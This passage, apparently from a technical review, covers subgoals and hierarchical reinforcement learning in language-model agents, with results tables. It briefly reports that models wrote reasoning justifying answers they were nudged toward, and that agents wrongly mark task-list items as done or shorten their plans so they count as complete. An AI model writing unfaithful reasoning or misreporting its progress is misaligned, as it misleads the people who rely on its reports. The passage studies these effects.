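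Reward can therefore create plans in a network without a built-in planner. This doesn't conflict much with the classical prediction that an agent gains no reward by dividing up a route it can already follow. In Sokoban, looking ahead increases the reward because it prevents mistakes that the agent can't undo. The plans are also complete routes, and their most obvious division, into one box and one target at a time, comes from the puzzle itself. The experiments tested whether the network represented future moves, but not whether it treated an intermediate square, such as a gap that several boxes must pass through, as a subgoal.

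### Subgoals learned by predicting other agents

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, reproduced on a small scale the order in which language models learn, first from prediction and later from reward. Their main task uses a 7-by-7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells, numbered 0 to 7. The agent must visit the colours in a set order, and a wrong colour ends the episode. Every task is made up of the pairs 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7, and each pair counts as one subgoal. In a second version, a simulated four-legged robot must reach coloured areas by controlling its eight joints, and each colour is a subgoal.

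The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers trained a network to predict the next action of agents that were already good at these tasks. The training data contained no rewards and no labels for the goals or subgoals. On the grid, each task consisted of three pairs, such as 0–1, 4–5, 2–3.
2. They trained linear probes to identify the agent's current subgoal from the network's activations on the grid task. The probes became more accurate as the agent's moves gave away where it was heading.
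3. They trained a *controller* for each subgoal, this time using the labels. A controller is a small change to the activations in one layer, and while it is switched on, the network acts to reach that subgoal. Switching on the right controllers in the right order solved new tasks that were longer than those in training. Controllers worked best in the middle of the network, although the probes could still read the subgoal in its last layer.
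4. They froze the network and trained a second one, the *metacontroller*, to produce the controllers without any labels. It had to choose controllers that made the first network's predictions more accurate, and it also had to learn when to change from one to the next.
5. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy that chose among the metacontroller's controllers, with a single reward for completing the whole task.

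The fourth step is the closest to discovering options. At each time t, the metacontroller proposes a new code z̃ₜ, a short list of numbers that determines a controller. A switch βₜ between 0 and 1 then sets how far the new code replaces the old one:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

If βₜ is 0, the old controller continues, and if βₜ is 1, the new one takes over. The switch therefore acts as a learned termination condition. During this training, the metacontroller had access to the whole recorded episode, including later steps, but the training penalized the amount of information in its codes. Although there was no penalty for switching itself, the switch stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped to nearly 1 when the agent changed subgoals. In the robot task, the switches matched the true subgoal changes almost perfectly.

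The policy in the fifth step could no longer look ahead. It chose a code and kept it until the switch triggered a new choice. It learned to complete the new tasks with a high success rate. On the grid, the new task was 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 0–1, 2–3, so the policy needed about six good choices, while an agent working one move at a time might need dozens. An agent that picked among the four pairs at random would find the right order about once in 4,096 (4⁶) attempts.

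GRPO failed on the same tasks. When Kobayashi and colleagues applied a version of it to the pretrained network, which chose one action at a time, only about one attempt in a million succeeded. At that rate, only about one in 62,500 groups of sixteen attempts would contain a success to learn from. The network could already reach every pair, but it tended to repeat the orders it had seen. None of the new task's changes from one pair to the next, such as 0–1 to 2–3, appears in the training tasks that the researchers list. If the network had a one in 16 chance of making each of the five unfamiliar changes, it would make them all about once in a million attempts. Randomness in single moves mostly changes the agent's route to a colour and seldom changes which colour it chooses.

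Better exploration explains only part of the advantage. A version that had to choose a new code at every step also had a high success rate at the start, but it didn't improve. Nachum and colleagues had found that hierarchy helped their simulated robots mainly through exploration, but here committing to a subgoal seems to have helped with credit assignment too.

Freezing the first network was essential. Reinforcement learning had a success rate close to zero when the researchers had trained that network jointly with the metacontroller. Most of the joint training runs settled on a single switch at the start of the episode, which resembles the form of option collapse in which one option runs throughout. The training objective allows this because the metacontroller has access to the whole episode. It can represent the entire task in one code, and a network that is still learning can adapt to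 carry out that code. Freezing the network prevents this adaptation, so the metacontroller has to use what the network already represents, which is one subgoal at a time. This explanation is an inference from the design, but it fits the results.

The tasks are toy environments whose design makes subgoals easy to find. The recorded agents pursued a few recurring subgoals, so the network recovered a structure that the researchers had put into its data. The researchers also trained the controllers in the third step to produce the right behaviour. The controllers' success therefore shows that a small change can make the network pursue a subgoal, but not that the network normally controls its behaviour in the same way. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution because the set-up is controlled, and say that larger models still need testing.

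Even so, the experiment suggests how language models could acquire implicit subgoals before receiving any reward, since the people whose writing they learn from also pursue subgoals. It also suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning may make poor use of them. The subgoals were already in the network when GRPO failed, and the added machinery made them useful for exploration.

### Planning in language models

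Rhyming verse is a convenient test of planning in language models, because the end of a line limits what can come before it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) followed up a 2025 finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic. Haiku was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, its activations at the line break contained a pattern for "rabbit", the word it then used as the rhyme. Inserting the pattern for a different word at that point made the new line end in that word in 70% of cases across 25 poems, and could also change the words leading up to it. Such patterns appeared in only about half of the poems examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the method missed some of its plans.

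Ma and Rui looked for the same thing in three families of openly available models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. They trained probes to predict the rhyme word from the activations at the line break. The probes worked well in the largest model of each family, although the rhyme word came about eight tokens later on average. In ordinary text, similar probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words.

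They then used *activation patching*, which replaces activations from one run of a model with those from another. If the first line ends in "fright", the second might end in "night". They replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a poem that had a different rhyme, and checked whether the second line switched to it. It switched in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Patching the last word of the first line did work in those two models, so they probably use the activations at that word directly when generating the rhyme. The probes had succeeded in all three models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information they found. The experiment used five pairs of prompts, and the result for Gemma has a wide margin of error (48% to 78%), but the contrast with the other two models is clear.

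A rhyme eight tokens away is a very short-range subgoal. A model may also choose a whole answer in advance. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. A model that does this must have had the answer before it wrote the reasoning, so the reasoning can't be a record of how it reached the answer.

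The closest evidence for an agent that acts over several turns comes from maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues. They used probes to predict the next ten moves of the language model GPT-OSS-20B from its activations just before and just after it reasoned in writing. The probes predicted all ten moves at once, so they couldn't use earlier moves to guess later ones. The best probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. For the first five moves together, the activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions, with all five moves right 7.3% of the time. Reasoning may therefore improve the choice of the next move at the expense of the longer plan.

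Random guessing, which would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, is a weak baseline. Routes through a maze often continue in the same direction, so a probe that detected only the rough direction of the goal would also beat it. Other probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with the agent and the goal usually within about two cells of their true positions. But the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than this map, so the probes may have missed some of the information the model had.

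The interventions didn't settle whether the model uses this information. When Arghal and colleagues patched a single layer at the positions where their probes had worked, the model's moves didn't change. Patching every layer at once did change the moves, but only when the patch was applied to the tokens describing the maze or to the token just before the move. The plan may be spread over many layers, or the model may work out each move in some other way. The researchers also ran the plan probes on mazes with a single goal, not on the mazes with keys from their behavioural tests, so the probes can't show whether the model represents a key as a subgoal. And because the study examined one finished model, it can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of reward.

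### Planning phrases during reinforcement learning

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning*, studied language models as they learned to solve mathematics problems through reinforcement learning. They divided the tokens the models wrote into planning and execution. To find planning phrases such as "Let's try a different approach", they collected short phrases from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted all other tokens as execution.

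They describe two overlapping phases. In the first, the models' predictions of execution tokens, which include the calculations, quickly became more certain. In the second, the models used a wider variety of planning phrases, and their solutions became longer and more accurate. Failures that another language model attributed to poor strategy also declined more than other failures. But some stronger models largely skipped the first phase, and Llama-3.1-8B never properly entered the second; its accuracy stalled and eventually fell.

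Wang and colleagues concluded that GRPO wastes effort by giving every token the same credit. Their alternative, Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment (HICRA), changes the advantage A of each planning token to

A + 0.2 × |A|

and leaves the other tokens alone. An advantage of +0.5 becomes +0.6, and one of −0.5 becomes −0.4. Planning phrases therefore get more credit in successful solutions and less blame in failed ones. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of problems solved. Besides two years of the AIME, it covers Olympiad, another set of competition problems.

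| Model | AIME 2024, GRPO → HICRA | AIME 2025, GRPO → HICRA | Olympiad, GRPO → HICRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.5 → 73.1 | 60.0 → 65.1 | 72.7 → 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.9 → 31.0 | 23.8 → 27.6 | 45.8 → 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 16.3 → 18.8 | 11.4 → 14.8 | 41.9 → 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.9 → 8.3 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 20.3 → 21.2 |

HICRA usually did better, but this doesn't establish that the phrases are plans. The final list includes "but", "so", "now" and "okay", which can occur anywhere in a calculation. The method also leaves out most real subgoals. A step such as "find the radius of the smaller circle" belongs to one problem, so it appears in few solutions and counts as execution, while the general phrase "need to find" counts as planning. Wang and colleagues showed that their curves look much the same after removing a random 30% of the phrases, but this can't show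 whether the phrases identify planning.

HICRA's formula also boosts these phrases whether or not they help. Suppose half the attempts succeed, and "let me verify" appears equally often in successes and failures. Under GRPO, the advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel out, but HICRA changes them to +0.6 and −0.4, so the phrase becomes more common. That might still improve the results, because a model that checks its work more often may make fewer mistakes, but the model wouldn't be any better at choosing subgoals. A useful control would give the same boost to an equally large set of common phrases unrelated to planning.

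Wang and colleagues believe that the models inherit this way of reasoning from human solutions in their pretraining data, then rediscover and use it during reinforcement learning. If so, reward mainly changes how often the models use planning language they already had. That would fit the prediction that outcome reward rarely creates subgoals by itself, but counting phrases can't show whether the models' implicit subgoals changed too.

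## Training language agents with explicit subgoals

HICRA relies on guesswork to identify which of a model's words are plans. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 avoid this. In most of them, the agent writes its current subgoal in a separate field, so the training algorithm can detect when one subgoal ends and the next begins. In another, a second model lists milestones in advance, and the agent earns rewards for progress through them. Language agents trained in these ways outperform similar agents trained without subgoals, but it is harder to tell which part of each method produces the improvement.

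### One model, three decisions

In HiPER, by Peng and colleagues, at every turn the model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then a subgoal, then an action. If it writes KEEP, it must copy the old subgoal word for word. According to the instructions, a subgoal should be a small objective that takes a few actions, and it cannot be the whole task or a single action.

The three decisions correspond to parts of the options framework. The choice between KEEP and SWITCH is a termination condition, writing a subgoal is choosing an option, and the action comes from the option's policy. If s is the state, o′ the old subgoal, o a new one and a the action, the probability of a turn is

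- π(switch | s, o′) × π(o | s) × π(a | s, o) if the agent switches
- π(keep | s, o′) × π(a | s, o′) if it keeps the old subgoal

One language model produces all three parts in order, so there is no separate manager. The formula is slightly idealized because the old subgoal is still in the prompt when the model writes a new one.

Consider the task "clean some cup and put it in cabinet" in ALFWorld, a household simulation in text. Peng and colleagues give an example of how a flat agent can fail, by going to the cabinet before it has picked up or cleaned the cup. A successful run might look like this, with invented values in the last column:

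| Turns | Subgoal | Actions | Value when the agent writes the subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Find a cup | Check one counter, check another, take the cup | 0.30 |
| 4–5 | Clean the cup | Go to the sink, wash the cup | 0.50 |
| 6–8 | Put the clean cup in a cabinet | Go to the cabinet, open it, put the cup inside | 0.70 |

The only reward is 1 at turn 8, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. GRPO would give every token in all eight turns the same advantage. HiPER computes a separate advantage for each kind of decision. It uses a second network, the critic, which has two outputs. V_high(s) estimates the return when the agent is about to write a new subgoal, and V_low(s, o) estimates the return when it is already pursuing subgoal o.

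**Subgoals.** HiPER treats each segment as one long step. For a segment of n turns that starts in state s and ends in state s′, it pools the rewards and compares the result with the critic's estimate:

δ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ V_high(s′) − V_high(s)

This has the same form as the Bellman equation for options. "Find a cup" took three turns and received no reward, so its δ is 0.9³ × 0.50 − 0.30, or about 0.06. The other two segments have δ of about 0.07 and 0.11. A subgoal's advantage also includes the δ of each later segment, discounted for the turns in between and multiplied by a further 0.95 per segment. For "find a cup" the total is about 0.17.

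**Actions.** Within a segment, HiPER makes the same comparison turn by turn using V_low. Suppose V_low is 0.52 at turn 4, when the agent has the dirty cup and the subgoal of cleaning it, and 0.60 once it reaches the sink. Going to the sink has a δ of 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.52, or 0.02. If the agent went to the cabinet instead and V_low there was 0.50, δ would be −0.07. On the last turn of a segment, the calculation uses V_high for the next state, so washing the cup gets credit for leaving the agent in a good position to choose its next subgoal. Unlike a worker in feudal reinforcement learning, the agent earns no reward for completing a subgoal.

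**Switching.** The gain from switching subgoals is V_high(s) − V_low(s, o′). At turn 4 the agent already has a cup, so continuing to look for one might be worth only 0.35, compared with 0.50 for choosing again, a gain of 0.15. HiPER multiplies the gain by 1 − β if the agent switched and by −β if it didn't, where β is the probability of switching. With β at 0.4, switching gets an advantage of 0.09 and keeping the current subgoal gets −0.06.

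Option-critic uses nearly the same comparison, but it usually sets the value of choosing again to the value of the best option, so continuing can never have a higher value. V_high is an average over the subgoals the model might write, so it can be lower than the value of continuing, in which case training makes the agent less likely to switch. If the model would only write the same subgoal again, the two values are equal and there is no training signal.

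Peng and colleagues prove that these advantages give the correct policy gradient on average if the critic is exact and they use full returns. Under similar conditions, they also prove that the action advantages vary no more than those of a flat method. Part of this reduction comes from replacing the rewards after the segment with the critic's estimate. The flat method in the theorem uses the complete return, but in practice flat methods often use a critic's estimate for later rewards too. The benefit of segments over an ordinary flat method is therefore probably smaller than the theorem suggests.

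### Results, and the share due to the format

Peng and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that matches a description. They compared HiPER with four flat methods. PPO trains a critic, as HiPER does. GRPO and RLOO compare whole attempts. GiGPO, the best earlier method, also compares actions that different attempts took from the same state, which gives each turn its own advantage. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

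| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3 | 14.1 | 5.5 | 19.5 |
| PPO | 68.2 | 82.8 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| RLOO | 69.7 | 75.5 | 52.1 | 65.7 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 85.4 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 95.3 | 97.4 | 71.4 | 83.3 |

With the larger model, HiPER failed about 72% less often than GiGPO on ALFWorld and about a third less often on WebShop. It also reached 80% success on ALFWorld in about 50 training steps, while PPO and GRPO needed about 140. The improvement over GiGPO was much larger on tasks with two objects to move (from 79.2% to 95.5%) than on tasks with one (from 97.7% to 100%). This fits the prediction that explicit subgoals help most on tasks where a flat agent struggles.

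The comparison between model sizes fits the prediction less well. HiPER eliminated about 85% of PPO's failures at both sizes and learned about 2.5 times faster with the small model and 2.8 times faster with the large one. By these measures, the more capable model benefited just as much. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, since neither model could do the tasks reliably before training.

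HiPER changes both the format in which the agent writes and the way it receives credit. To separate the two, Peng and colleagues trained PPO, GRPO and GiGPO on ALFWorld with HiPER's format in place of ReAct, the common format in which an agent reasons freely and then acts. These are the results for the 1.5B model:

| Method | ReAct format | Subgoal format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3 | 2.9 |
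| PPO | 68.2 | 81.3 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| HiPER | – | 95.3 |

PPO is the flat method most like HiPER. Adding the format improved PPO's result by 13.1 points, and HiPER was another 14.0 points better, so the format accounts for about half of the total gain. GiGPO with the format came within 4.2 points of HiPER. The format did not help GRPO, and it lowered the untrained model's result.

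However, the two formats differ in more than the subgoal. ReAct requires reasoning before every action, while HiPER's format has no field for reasoning, so some of PPO's gain could come from having shorter outputs to learn. The subgoal also reappears in the next prompt, which otherwise includes only the most recent observations, so it may help partly as memory. An agent that copied forward a note about its progress might get some of the same benefit.

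### The penalty for keeping a subgoal

Unlike the flat methods, HiPER also deducts a small amount of reward on every turn when the agent writes KEEP. Peng and colleagues added this penalty to encourage exploration and to stop the agent from committing to one subgoal for a whole episode, which is one of the two classical forms of option collapse.

The penalty has a large effect. Without it, the 1.5B model completed only 76.6% of ALFWorld tasks, fewer than PPO with the same subgoal format. With penalties between 0.1 and 0.5, it completed 90.9% to 95.3%, and the headline result comes from the best setting, 0.3. At two of the other settings, HiPER was within a point of GiGPO with the subgoal format. The 14-point gap between PPO and HiPER therefore can't all be due to credit assignment. The comparison lacks a control that trains PPO with both the format and the penalty.

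In one published run, the agent had to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. It took ten turns and wrote KEEP on seven of them. At 0.3 each, the penalties would total 2.1, compared with a reward of 10 for success. The penalty also encourages the agent to finish quickly, which may help even if its subgoals are no better.

In the classical work, a deliberation cost discourages options from ending too soon. Peng and colleagues needed a penalty with the opposite effect, which suggests that their agents were more inclined to switch subgoals too rarely than too often. This makes sense for a language model, which can write a subgoal as broad as the task itself. But they report only success rates for the agent without the penalty, so its collapse into a single subgoal is a plausible explanation that the reported results don't confirm.

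The penalty didn't cause the other form of collapse, in which an agent writes SWITCH on every turn, even though doing so would avoid the penalty. On ALFWorld, the agents switched more often early in training, then settled into keeping each subgoal for several turns.

The published runs don't divide into subgoals as neatly as the cup example. In the run where the agent cools a cup, its first subgoal was "find and cool a cup", but it switched subgoals as soon as it had picked the cup up, before cooling it. Its next subgoal was to cool the cup and put it in a cabinet, and it switched again after the cooling. The agent switched at sensible points, but before completing either subgoal. HiPER's training never checks whether a subgoal is complete, so it gives the agent no direct incentive to make a subgoal's wording match what it does before switching.

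In a published WebShop run, the agent's first subgoal repeated almost every requirement of the task, although the agent was instructed not to write the whole task. It switched subgoals only once after that, to nearly the same sentence with the colour moved to the front. The run lasted five turns, so there was little to divide into subgoals. Even so, counting switches would not show that the agent came close to having one subgoal for the whole episode.

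### Milestones from a stronger model

MiRA uses subgoals in the reward rather than having the agent write them. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) used it to train Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter open model, to use websites such as an online shop, a map and a code repository. Before each task begins, a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divides the task into a fixed number of milestones, usually four. For example, the milestones for finding the total of an invoice are to go to the invoices section, search for the invoice, open it and identify the total. The agent never sees the milestones; it reads the task, its past actions and the current page, and writes only the next action.

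Training uses the milestones as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks after each step of a recorded run which milestones the agent has reached.
2. The algorithm turns these checks into a progress score between 0 and 1 for every step, using only runs that ended in success. The score rises evenly between milestones. If a run has three milestones, the agent reaches the first two at steps 2 and 4, and the run ends at step 9, the score is 0.5 at step 3 and about 0.87 at step 7. The last milestone counts as reached only when the run ends, so the score keeps rising during the final steps.
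3. A network learns to predict the progress score from the page and the agent's past actions.
4. During reinforcement learning, the agent earns an extra reward of 0.3 times the change in predicted progress at each step. Full success earns 1, so progress through a whole task adds at most 0.3.

A separate model evaluates whether the agent has completed the task, and another critic learns only from that result. The extra reward is a form of reward shaping, which can mislead the agent if the progress estimate is wrong.

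On WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of 165 web tasks, Gemma's success rate rose from 6.4% to 43.0%. Most of this increase came before the milestones played any part:

| Training | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4 |
| Imitation of demonstrations | 30.9 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning without the progress reward | about 35 |
| Imitation, then the full method | 43.0 |

The fair baseline for the milestones is therefore 35%, so they add about 8 points, or 13 tasks. That is still a substantial gain. WebRL, a strong earlier method, also reached only 35.1% with the same model. Other parts of the algorithm mattered as much. When Wang and colleagues kept the milestones but replaced the rule for updating the agent with a more common one, success fell to about 33%.

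The milestones are an imperfect measure of success. In a test on runs by a trained agent, about 21% of the runs that reached every milestone still failed the task, and about 40% of the successful runs missed at least one, in some cases because the agent found another valid route. The share of milestones reached was more useful as a rough score. It was higher for the successful run in about 84% of pairings of a successful run with a failed one, counting ties as half.

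The agent's mistakes also changed. Before reinforcement learning, it got stuck partway in about a third of its runs, often by repeating the same actions. After training with milestones, this fell to about 21%, compared with 25% for WebRL. But the agent stopped with a wrong answer more often, in about 31% of runs. Milestones such as "open the invoice" help an agent reach the right page, but they do less to help it read the page correctly. Wang and colleagues also point out that the extra reward doesn't help if the agent can't reach the first milestone. Reaching that milestone is still the classical exploration problem, only earlier in the task.

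### Stored data, short summaries and folded histories

Three other systems keep the division into subgoals but change what the agent learns from or what it can see.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, trained an agent *offline*, using stored runs instead of new attempts. In their system, GLIDER, one language model acts as both manager and worker, depending on its prompt. It first imitates demonstrations at both levels, then learns from a mixture of stored runs which subgoals and actions led to higher returns. The manager receives the task's reward, while the worker receives 1 for completing its subgoal and 0 otherwise, an arrangement close to Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding.

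*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes STEP-HRL, which replaces the agent's growing transcript with a much shorter input. The worker receives only its subgoal, the current observation and a short summary of progress on that subgoal, which the agent rewrites at every step. The manager receives the task, the list of completed subgoals, the latest summary and the current observation.

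With Mistral 7B, STEP-HRL completed 97.0% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 74.8% for GLIDER. Its input stayed about the same length throughout a run. On one type of task, STEP-HRL was slower than an ordinary agent at the first step (1.8 seconds against 1.3) because it writes a summary as well as an action. By step 40, it was faster (1.6 seconds against 1.9).

Much of this success came from imitation. Another language model, from DeepSeek, had divided expert runs into subgoals and written the summaries that the agent learned to copy. Zhen and colleagues found that the agent beat the earlier methods after imitating these examples, before any reinforcement learning. They list the dependence on good examples as a limitation. Another is that the agent sometimes ends a subgoal too early or too late, which can give the manager wrong information about what the worker has done when it plans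 the next step.

Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HIPIF*, train an agent without expert runs or separate annotators. The agent keeps the full record of its current subgoal but *folds* each finished one, replacing all its steps with the subgoal and the last observation. After every action, the agent writes a short assessment of whether the subgoal is complete, then either continues or writes a new one. Training uses GRPO with the task's reward of 10 for success and several penalties of 0.1. These penalties apply to faults such as writing a subgoal that mentions no object or place in the environment, or repeating an action that produces the same result for the third time within a subgoal.

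Written assessments helped the agent end subgoals at the right time. In one task, the agent had to put two rolls of toilet paper in a toilet. A version without the assessments placed the first roll and then switched to the subgoal of placing the second, although it hadn't found one. The full version kept searching. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the full version completed 96.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 87.8% without the assessments and 90.3% without the penalties for bad subgoals and repeated actions.

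Diao and colleagues report 73.9% for a version without subgoals, but that version has no folding either, so the comparison can't show which of the two helped. That version's ALFWorld results are also identical to those of PPO and another flat method in all six task categories, which suggests a copying error. With a 7-billion-parameter model, removing both subgoals and folding lowered success from 99.2% to 87.5%.

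The same experiments also tested HiPER independently, with less favourable results than the original ones. With the 3-billion-parameter model, HiPER completed 88.3% of ALFWorld tasks and GiGPO 93.8%, whereas Peng and colleagues had found HiPER ahead. On two other benchmarks, VirtualHome and ScienceWorld, HiPER did slightly worse than plain GRPO. One possible reason is that Peng and colleagues gave the agent a list of every available action at each turn, while Diao and colleagues gave it only templates such as "take [object] from [place]". HiPER's advantage may depend on such details, and perhaps on how carefully each team tuned the penalty.

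### Where the subgoals came from

The five methods differ in who writes the subgoals, who judges them and what the agent is rewarded for.

| Method | Who writes the subgoals | Who or what ends or checks them | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPER | The agent | The agent, by writing SWITCH | The task, with a penalty for keeping a subgoal |
| MiRA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | The task, plus predicted progress |
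| GLIDER | The agent as manager, after imitating demonstrations | A number of steps that can vary by subgoal | The task for the manager, the subgoal for the worker |
| STEP-HRL | The agent as manager, after imitating another model's labels | The agent, together with each action | The task for the manager, the subgoal for the worker |
| HIPIF | The agent | The agent, after a written assessment | The task, with penalties for clear errors |

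None of these agents had to discover subgoals the way Q-Cut or option-critic does. In MiRA, GLIDER and STEP-HRL, the subgoals came from a stronger model or from demonstrations. HiPER and HIPIF had no such examples, but their designers instructed the model to write short subgoals, and the model had already learned in pretraining that cups are washed at a sink. For the task "put a clean knife in sidetable", a trained HiPER agent wrote subgoals for finding the knife, cleaning it and putting it on the table, all of which follow from the wording of the task.

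These subgoals tend to end at bottlenecks. Every successful run has to pass through a state in which the agent is holding the knife, and the agent switched subgoals there. But pretraining could explain this match as well as reward could, and Peng and colleagues show subgoals only from trained agents, not from the same model before training.

Training improved the models' use of subgoals. The subgoal format lowered the untrained Qwen model's success rate from 8.3% to 2.9%, but it improved the final results of training with PPO and GiGPO. Diao and colleagues saw a similar drop when they prompted larger models to divide tasks and fold their histories without training them to do so. On ALFWorld, GPT-4o fell from 48.0% to 42.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 60.3% to 47.3%. Knowing sensible subgoals was not enough for these models to benefit from writing them down, though both are old and newer models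 may handle such a format better.

The experiments also leave open how much the content of the subgoals matters. HiPER's credit assignment needs segments, but any rule that divides a run would supply them. Researchers could keep the algorithm but start new segments at a fixed interval, as FeUdal Networks and HIRO do, perhaps every three turns. Or they could let the agent choose the boundaries and replace each subgoal with a meaningless label. If these versions did nearly as well, most of the benefit would come from better estimates of credit, whereas a large drop in performance would mean that the subgoals' wording helps the agent choose its actions.

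## What written plans and task lists do while an agent works

An agent can keep written subgoals without special training if its harness gives it a task list. The list might help the agent organize a long task, or the agent might update it but rarely act on it. Experiments from 2026 tested this by removing plans, changing them, or forcing agents to follow them.

### How a task list works

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, published the full instructions for one such list. It works as follows:

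1. On the first turn, the harness tells the agent to write a plan before doing anything else, unless the task is trivial.
2. The agent writes the plan by calling a tool. Each item has a short description and a status, which is pending, in progress or completed. The agent is supposed to keep exactly one item in progress.
3. Before every later turn, the harness shows the agent the current list and reminds it to keep the list up to date.
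4. When the agent finishes an item, it marks the item as completed and starts another. To change anything, it sends the whole list again, and the new version replaces the old one.

If the agent is fixing a bug in how a program reads dates, the list might contain "find the function that parses dates" (completed), "write a test that reproduces the bug" (in progress), "fix the function" (pending) and "run the tests" (pending). The tool only stores this text. It doesn't restrict the agent's next action or check whether an item marked completed is done.

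A completion mark resembles an option's termination condition, but it has less effect. An option stops controlling the agent's actions when it terminates, whereas marking an item as completed changes only the list, and the agent can keep working on that item. The mark also combines the decision to stop with success at reaching the subgoal, which the options framework treats separately. An option for reaching a doorway can end in the wrong place, and the low subgoal value there shows that it failed. The task list has no status for an item that the agent tried and abandoned. The agent can leave the item pending, mark it as completed anyway, or drop it from the next version.

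The agent itself decides when an item on its task list is done, so one mistake can lead to others. If it wrongly marks an item as done, the list shows that item as done on every later turn, which gives the agent a reason not to check it again. If a list has eight items marked as done and each mark has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all eight are right only about 66% of the time.

Even a correctly completed plan may not solve the task. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could revise the rest of their plan after each step. On ALFWorld, these agents completed every step of every plan but solved only 55% to 66% of the tasks. An agent that can rewrite its plan can finish it by making it shorter or easier.

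*Spine* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which completing a subtask works more like ending an option. The agent opens a subtask with one command and closes it with another, submitting a short result such as "diagnostic tests pass". The harness replaces the details of the subtask in the model's context with that result, and the agent returns to the larger task. This keeps the context short, but it probably makes a premature completion harder to notice, because the agent no longer sees the output that might reveal the mistake.

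### What the list changed when everything else stayed the same

Fan and colleagues tested their list on four models, using 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. They ran each model with the list, then again without the list tool, its instructions or its reminders, keeping everything else the same. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the average cost per task, without and with the list.

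| Model | SWE-bench solved | SWE-bench cost | Terminal-Bench solved | Terminal-Bench cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6 → 25.2 | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0 → 13.5 | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6 → 44.0 | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1 → 28.1 | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8 → 65.8 | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1 → 44.9 | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 128B | 69.0 → 68.6 | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3 → 37.1 | $3.71 → $2.22 |

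On SWE-bench, the task list nearly doubled the weakest model's success rate. For the two strongest models, it cut costs by about 30% and left success nearly unchanged. The weakest model's gain on SWE-bench was the only statistically significant change in success.

The list appears to have helped the weakest model mainly by keeping it working long enough to attempt a repair. Without the list, the model's median run on SWE-bench lasted 5 turns, and 68.6% of its runs ended before it had edited any code. With the list, the median rose to 40 turns and the share without an edit fell to 27.8%. But the list didn't make the edits more reliable. Among runs that included an edit, the share that solved the task fell from about 43% to 35%, perhaps because the additional runs with edits involved harder tasks.

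The strongest models almost always made an edit, with or without the list. The list shortened their median runs from 108 to 74 turns for Nemotron-3 550B and from 68 to 53 for Mistral, mostly by reducing the checks they ran after editing. The last item on a list may give an agent a clear place to stop. Much of the checking was apparently redundant, but some of it may have been useful, since success fell slightly in all four comparisons for these two models.

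The 120B model fits neither pattern. On SWE-bench, the list made its runs longer and more expensive, and the share of runs that ended without an edit rose from 15.6% to 24.4%.

Without the list, all four models could still plan in their reasoning, and their basic instructions still told them to explore the code, make changes, test them and report what they had done. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a stored list with reminders rather than of planning itself. It also can't separate the effect of the subgoals from that of the reminders. A reminder on every turn that the task was unfinished might have kept the weakest model working just as well, so a version with that reminder and no list would be a useful control. Fan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so small differences could be due to chance.

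### Planning the whole task or one step at a time

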